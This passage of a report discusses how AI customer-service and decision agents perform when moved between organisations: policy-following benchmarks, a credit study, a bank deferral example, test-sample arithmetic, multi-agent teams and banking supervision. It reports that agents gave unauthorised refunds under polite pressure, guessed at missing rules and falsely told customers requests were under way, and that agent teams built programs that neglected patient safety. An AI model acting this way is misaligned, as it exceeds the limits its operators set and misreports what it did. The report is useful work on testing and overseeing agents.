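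### Following an organisation's written rules

Researchers can imitate a move between organisations by keeping the same language model and changing its instructions. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight invented organisations, including a carmaker, a recruiting firm and a healthcare provider. The team listed what each organisation's chatbot could and could not discuss. For example, the carmaker's chatbot could quote crash-test ratings but not mention other manufacturers. They put these lists in the instructions of seven models and tested the models with 5,920 requests.

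Each model correctly handled more than 95% of the plainly permitted requests, but between 13% (GPT-5) and 40% (Gemma 3) of the plainly forbidden ones. When the wording of forbidden requests disguised their purpose, the models correctly handled between 3% and 20%.

Performance also varied with the organisation. On average, the seven models correctly handled 43% of plainly forbidden requests for the carmaker and 12% for the recruiting firm, and every model did worse for the recruiting firm. But the two organisations had different requests as well as different rules, so the recruiting firm's requests may have been harder.

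The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Choi and colleagues counted a reply to a forbidden request as correct only if the chatbot explicitly refused. The carmaker's chatbot would fail if a customer asked it to compare the company's cars with a rival's and it described only the company's cars, even though the carmaker might be quite happy with that reply.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, instead checked whether each reply included what it should and left out what it shouldn't. They generated 30 companies with a total of 882 rules. When a request involved only one rule, the five models they compared made errors in 2% to 4% of cases. Some of the improvement over the earlier study may come from newer models, since this study used GPT-5.5 and the earlier one used GPT-5.

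The same five models made errors in 16% to 49% of cases when a request involved several rules. Suppose a company allows its chatbot to describe products but not to give personal medical advice, and a customer with diabetes asks which lunch to choose. The chatbot should describe the lunches without recommending one for the customer's condition. Models often did one part correctly but not the other. Across all nine models in the full test, the error rate was 33.1%.

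Such requests are common. Of 1,000 hand-labelled conversations from chatbots already in use, 47.6% involved more than one rule. A company whose rules overlap a lot could therefore get a much less reliable chatbot than a company with a few separate rules, even if both use the same model and write their rules clearly. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues did not compare companies by how much their rules overlapped.

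### Finding the right rule and then applying it

τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, puts nearly all of a company's rules on one page, which real organisations rarely do. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the agent receives a written policy for an airline, a shop or a telephone company and must either carry out a customer's request or refuse it. To pass, it has to leave the company's database in the correct state.

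*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added an invented bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The average task needs information from about 19 of them. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet may ask the agent to freeze a card even though the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. The documents also name 51 tools, which the agent can't use until it finds them there.

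The best agent, which used GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when the researchers gave agents the documents containing the relevant rules, the best result was 39.7%, from Claude 4.5 Opus, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. In July, *Learning on the Job* (2026) reported that the best published results were still about 25%. Models have improved quickly since, so these figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

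*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, found the same pattern. Seven AI models each read a company's documents and internal chats and wrote a customer-service agent, which then dealt with simulated customers. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences between them came from how the seven models had organised the company's knowledge. One company, an airline, had more than 10,000 documents, most of them irrelevant.

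In most failures, the agent already had the rule it needed. At the airline, about four in ten requests failed even when the agent had every relevant rule. Some agents didn't ask the customer for a decisive detail, and others misapplied an exception.

This complicates the comparison with predictive models. An agent that can't apply a complicated refund rule will fail at any airline with such a rule, including the airline where it was first tested. Moving the agent to a new site doesn't cause this weakness, just as it didn't cause the label leakage in Epic's first sepsis model.

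Rule changes are more like a change of site. Devanathan and colleagues updated the companies' policies five times and had the builders revise their agents. Agents that searched the airline's original documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on changed rules than on new ones, probably because they could still find the old versions. The gap was only 3 to 7 points when the builder had rewritten the rules as organized notes or prompts. A company that keeps its old policies may therefore get a worse agent than one that deletes them, even if their current rules are identical.

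The harm from an error also differs, because a nurse can ignore a false sepsis alert after losing some time to it, while an agent may have paid out money before anyone notices. When customers politely asked for exceptions they weren't entitled to, such as a refund despite a 72-hour cancellation rule, about nine in ten of the airline's agents paid, even when they had the rule. Most of the agents that refused had been built to work through a checklist first.

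### Goals that nobody wrote down

All of this assumes that somebody wrote the rule down. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) argues that formal documents rarely contain the informal rules and exceptions that experienced staff use. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) adds that even a written rule usually doesn't include when it stops applying. For example, a company's manual may tell staff to show empathy before offering an upset customer a solution. Experienced staff know that some customers only want to know how much their refund is and get angrier with each expression of sympathy, but the manual doesn't include this exception.

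*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of agents in workplace teams, gives examples of norms that would be hard to put in a manual. One agent treated an executive as someone who should handle routine requests. Agents also had access to information that they should not have shared with everyone. A new employee might make either mistake, but colleagues would probably correct it within a few days.

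To measure what agents do when a rule is missing, Devanathan and colleagues removed decisive clauses from two of the 17 rules at a second invented company, which sells computing for AI models, and had the builders start again. The share of requests that the agents resolved fell by a median of 15 percentage points. Adding irrelevant pages or old drafts with visible dates did no harm.

One of the missing clauses named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Without that clause, the agent should have left the team blank or passed the request to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such request. They sent each one to a team mentioned only in a note marked as no longer applicable, and told the customer that it was on its way.

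The experiment shows that agents may fill a gap with a plausible guess. It doesn't measure how often real companies have such gaps, and the researchers chose clauses that decided the outcome. An organisation can reduce the risk by telling the agent to consult staff when no rule applies, but this works only if the agent recognises the gap. In the empathy example, the agent could miss the gap because it would find a rule that seems to fit.

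Lending offers a second test, because lenders differ in which risks they accept. Weller and Barkett gave five language models 600 past applicants from a German credit dataset. The lender had rated half of the applicants good and half bad. At first, the researchers told the models nothing about the lender's policy.

| Model | Applicants rated good | Agreement with the lender |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 5.5% | 52.5% |
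| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2% | 53.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.5% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 50.5% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0% | 48.3% |

A lender that replaced DeepSeek-v3.2 with GPT-5.4-mini and changed nothing else would accept about 12 times as many of these applicants. Each model in effect applied its own threshold, without an instruction on how to weigh a bad loan against a lost customer. None matched the lender's actual decisions much more often than a coin toss would.

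Explaining the lender's policy didn't help much. When Weller and Barkett described how heavily the lender had weighed each fact, the cosine similarity never rose above 0.21. They also gave the models feedback on their own decisions. After Grok 4.1 Fast was told that it had been approving a smaller share of applicants than the lender's historical 70%, it rated 99.5% of applicants good. Someone recalibrating an ordinary credit model could have changed the intercept by exactly the amount needed.

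A logistic regression fitted to the lender's own decisions agreed with them 71.5% of the time. A model fitted to past decisions picks up some of an organisation's unwritten practice, because the records contain traces of it. An agent that works only from instructions lacks this advantage, but it may also avoid some of the harm. The lender had given weight to applicants' sex and to whether they were foreign workers, and a regression copies that. After reading the lender's policy, the five language models put more weight on the length and size of the loan, but four of them put less on foreign-worker status.

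Weller and Barkett could not tell whether the models failed because the description left out tacit knowledge, because they resisted a discriminatory policy, or because they were bad at judging credit from a list of facts.

Organisations could also write down more of what their staff know. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) proposes a shared record that agents can consult. If experts keep resolving the same mismatch in the same way, the organisation would store their solution as a rule. This could gradually close the gaps that people notice, but it would miss mistakes that nobody corrects. At Michigan, the surge in sepsis alerts came to light because nurses complained.

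### What remains inference

Experiments have shown that agents follow some sets of written rules more closely than others, that they perform worse when a rule is removed, and that different models make very different decisions when the policy is unstated. Most of these results come from invented companies and simulated customers. It is plausible that unwritten goals cause many failures in real organisations, but the evidence is mainly argument and workplace observation.

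No study described here moved the same working agent from one real organisation to another and measured the change in performance. None compared an agent with a predictive model on the same move either, so any claim that agents lose more or less performance than a sepsis score is an inference. The Boston readmission test comes closest, but it moved a fine-tuned predictor that took no actions and received no local policies. Penda's 15 clinics shared one set of guidelines and one records system, so the study doesn't show how AI Consult would perform at another clinic network that installed Penda's prompt unchanged.

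## How can an organisation test an agent that worked elsewhere?

There is little published evidence on moving an agent between real organisations, so an organisation that adopts one has to rely mostly on its own tests. It can adapt the checks that hospitals use for sepsis scores, but each check is more complicated for an agent because it holds conversations and takes actions.

### What changes in each check

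| Check on a predictive model | Equivalent for an agent | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Score past records | Repeat past tasks in a copy of the organisation's systems | Staff have to agree on the right result, and someone has to play the customer |
| Silent evaluation | The agent drafts messages and actions but can't carry them out | Each draft shows only the next step |
| Alert threshold | A rule for when the agent must ask a person | The agent's own confidence may be a poor guide |
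| Track the share of cases flagged | Track the shares of requests granted, refused and passed to staff | A correct decision can come with a misleading explanation |

To test an agent on last year's customer requests, a bank creates a copy of each customer's records as they were when the request arrived. The agent works on this copy, so it can use its tools without touching real accounts. Analysts then compare the agent's messages and its changes to the records with the result that staff consider right.

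The original decision may not be the right result, because employees make mistakes and past practice can be unfair. Having two experienced employees judge each case separately is safer. If they disagree, the bank may have found a rule that nobody has written down, and it should decide what the rule is before counting the agent's answer as wrong.

A recorded conversation also contains only the answers to questions that staff asked, so it has no reply if the agent asks something else. The bank can instead have an employee or a second language model play the customer, using a list of facts.

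In a silent evaluation, the agent drafts the next step in a live case, but the employee handling it doesn't see the draft. The conversation then follows the employee's choice, so the bank never learns what would have happened if the agent's choice had been used. A bank might instead show staff each draft for approval. That saves work, but busy employees may approve poor drafts, so the approval rate will tend to overstate the agent's quality.

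Like an alert threshold, the rule for when an agent should ask a person depends on costs. Suppose a check by an employee costs $10 and always catches an error, while an uncaught error costs $500. The agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10/500, or 2%. Few banks will know that chance for an individual request, and an agent that reports 98% confidence may be wrong far more often than 2% of the time. A rule is more dependable if it uses facts that ordinary software can check, such as the sum involved or whether a document is missing.

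Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi refined their warning rules in a similar way, but their tool only gave advice, so they didn't have to test what happens when a model acts.

### A loan-hardship agent moves to another bank

Suppose a lender, Alder Bank, uses an agent to deal with borrowers who can't make their loan payments. The agent can grant a deferral, which lets the borrower postpone some payments. It has worked well for a year, and now Birch Bank, a lender with different policies, adopts it.

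| | Alder Bank | Birch Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Longest deferral | Three monthly payments | Two monthly payments |
| Evidence of hardship | The borrower's word | A document, such as a redundancy letter |
| Interest during the deferral | None | Normal rate |
| Borrower is 60 or more days behind | Deferral allowed | Specialist staff take over |

Birch needs to change more than these rules in Alder's instructions, because the two banks want different things from a deferral. Alder grants deferrals as a quick favour to keep customers happy. Birch has noticed that many of its borrowers fall behind again after a deferral, and it would rather spend longer finding payments they can afford. Unless its instructions include that preference, the agent may keep offering deferrals as the easiest way to close a request.

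| Part of the instructions | Birch's version |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help borrowers who can't make their payments to reach an arrangement that they can afford and that Birch's policy allows |
| Priorities, highest first | Follow the law and Birch's policy; make sure the borrower understands the cost; find an arrangement that will last; reply quickly |
| Forbidden actions | Defer more than two payments; promise a deferral before the evidence arrives; change an interest rate; discuss the loan with anyone except a named borrower |
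| Ask a person if | The borrower is 60 or more days behind, had a deferral in the past year, disputes the debt or mentions abuse or self-harm; or no rule fits the case |

If the priorities were not ranked, an agent choosing between a quick reply and a proper explanation of the interest would have to guess which Birch preferred.

Birch should draw most of its test set from ordinary requests in its own records. It should also add cases where its policy and Alder's lead to different results, since these show whether the agent still follows any of Alder's rules.

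| Request | Right result at Alder | Right result at Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Lost job, has a redundancy letter, wants three months | Defer three payments | Offer two, state the interest, and discuss what the borrower can afford afterwards |
| Working hours cut, no documents | Defer | Ask for a payslip and promise nothing yet |
| 75 days behind, wants one month | Defer one payment | Pass to specialist staff |
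| Has a letter, wants one month, asks whether it costs anything | Defer and say that it is free | Give the cost and defer only if the borrower accepts it |

Alder's rules could remain in places that nobody thinks to edit. The agent may write "two months" to the borrower and then submit a form where Alder's developers set the default to three. Birch therefore has to check the account as well as the message.

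The set also needs cases that no rule covers, such as a borrower whose home has flooded but whose income hasn't changed. It should include borrowers who politely press for a third month, because most of the airline agents that Devanathan's team tested gave in to similar requests.

### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the agent makes no errors in *n* test cases. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

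*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

The last column of the table assumes that Birch receives 20,000 hardship requests a year.

| Cases tested, with no errors | Error rate could still be up to | Errors a year could still be up to |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 590 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

A single error in 300 cases would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

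The formula assumes that each case is drawn independently from the requests the agent will receive. If Birch's staff write 30 stories and reword each one ten times, the resulting 300 tests are not independent. An agent that misunderstands one story will probably get most of its versions wrong, so the 300 tests may provide little more evidence than 30 cases would. Similarly, running the same case repeatedly shows whether the agent is consistent, but not how it handles other borrowers.

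An overall error rate can also hide a problem with the cases that matter most. If Alder's and Birch's policies conflict in 5% of requests, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 such cases. Even if the agent gets all 15 right, its true error rate on conflict cases could be as high as 18%. To lower that limit to 1%, Birch needs to test 300 conflict cases, and the agent must get them all right. Birch should report these results separately, because adding them to the random sample would make conflict cases about half of the total, roughly ten times their real share.

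Testing alone can't rule out very rare harm. Suppose Birch wants to be confident that the agent tells an abusive former partner about a borrower's finances in fewer than one in 10,000 requests. Birch would need about 30,000 relevant cases without an error, more than it receives in a year.

Restricting what the agent can do takes less work. Birch can program the deferral tool to reject any deferral of more than two payments, and a programmer can test that limit in an afternoon. It can also stop the agent from opening an account until the borrower has passed the bank's usual identity check. Even with these limits, the agent can still promise to defer a third payment in a message that doesn't go through the tool.

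Approval by staff helps too, but Birch has to measure how much. If the agent makes errors in 1% of requests and staff catch four out of five, errors remain in 0.2% of requests. Birch can estimate the share that staff catch by putting deliberately wrong drafts into a training exercise.

### When several agents share the work

Birch might use one agent to read borrowers' documents, another to apply the policy and a third to write replies. Each agent could pass its own tests while the three together grant the wrong deferrals.

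*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks that included writing a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of septic patients and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, while a budget of $1,000 would pay for treating only 14 patients. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to favour.

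Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. Across five models, the share of septic patients caught was about 24 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those written by a single agent. The coders tended to stick to their own part of the program, even when they saw that the whole program would harm patients. The researchers then tried several changes to the teams.

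| Change to the team | Gain in septic patients caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (could be chance) |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| One coder in charge of safety | 26 |
| Specification and safety lead | 32 |

The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work, and every coder received it. The specification alone helped some models much more than others. Only a specification and a safety lead together reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. Having agents review each other's work did not do this reliably, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems.

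The specification didn't make the coders more likely to test the finished program, but Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder's decisions more cautious. Teams with a safety lead, who could change any part of the program, tested the whole program more often. Birch could likewise make one agent or employee responsible for the final result, and test the team from the borrower's first message to the final state of the account.

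An agent wrote the specification, so the experiment doesn't show how well one written by a bank's own staff would work. The measure also rewards caution, because a program that treated everyone would catch every septic patient. A hospital that cared more about cost might not consider the extra treatment an improvement.

### When the vendor updates the model

A clean result on 300 cases applies only to the model that was tested. If the vendor replaces that model, the agent may behave differently even if Birch's instructions and tools stay the same.

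The sepsis experiment shows how large the change can be. With Claude Opus 4.1, the team of agents did about 5 points worse than a single agent. With the later Opus 4.6, it did 35 points worse, and with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 59 points worse. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company that had tested its team with Opus 4.1 could not have predicted the effect of an upgrade, and a good result on one task would not have shown that the team would do well on the other.

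These figures compare a team with a single agent on the same model, so they don't show that the later models were worse overall. An upgrade may well fix more errors than it introduces. But the new errors may occur in cases that the old version handled correctly, which staff may have stopped checking because they trust the agent.

Birch can require in its contract that the vendor announce each update in advance and keep the old version available while Birch tests the new one. Birch then runs both versions on the same cases, and its staff first review those where the results differ. If the update has raised the error rate to 1%, a test of 300 independent cases has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance is about 78%.

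A test set becomes less reliable with use. Each time Birch rewrites the instructions to fix a failed case, the agent gets better at that case but not necessarily at similar ones. The Toronto team ran a second silent trial on new kidney scans for much the same reason. Birch should set aside some cases that nobody uses when revising the instructions, and add new ones from recent months.

Birch also has to retest the agent after changing its own rules. If Birch shortens its longest deferral to one payment, some of the agreed results in the test set become wrong, and staff have to correct them before running the test again.

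### What supervisors have said about agents

American bank supervisors have given banks many questions to consider but few firm requirements. SR 26-2, the federal guidance on models from April 2026, leaves out generative and agentic AI because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, stresses that the general expectations about managing risk still apply to these systems, so they are not exempt.

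The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have. Tolomia (2026) cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order that covers what most people call AI, including customer-service agents. The framework suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Its example is a simple agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. On that reasoning, Birch could begin with modest testing while staff approve every draft,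 and demand much stronger evidence before letting the agent change accounts by itself.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises a framework under which a bank may record what an agent is and isn't meant to do, what data and systems it can use, and when a person must review its work. The bank may reassess these limits after any material change, and monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework also distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who watches the agent and can step in. A person watching the agent is of little use for Birch's deferrals if the agent tells the borrower the result before that person can react.

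Banks don't have to follow any of this. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect them to use the document to assess themselves. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have similar material. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September.

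In health care, neither the disclosures that vendors must make under an expiring federal rule nor the Joint Commission's voluntary certificate shows whether a product works at a particular hospital. A hospital could still borrow the OCC's approach of applying stricter controls where errors would do more harm. An agent that drafts appointment reminders would then need far less testing than one that can cancel a scan.
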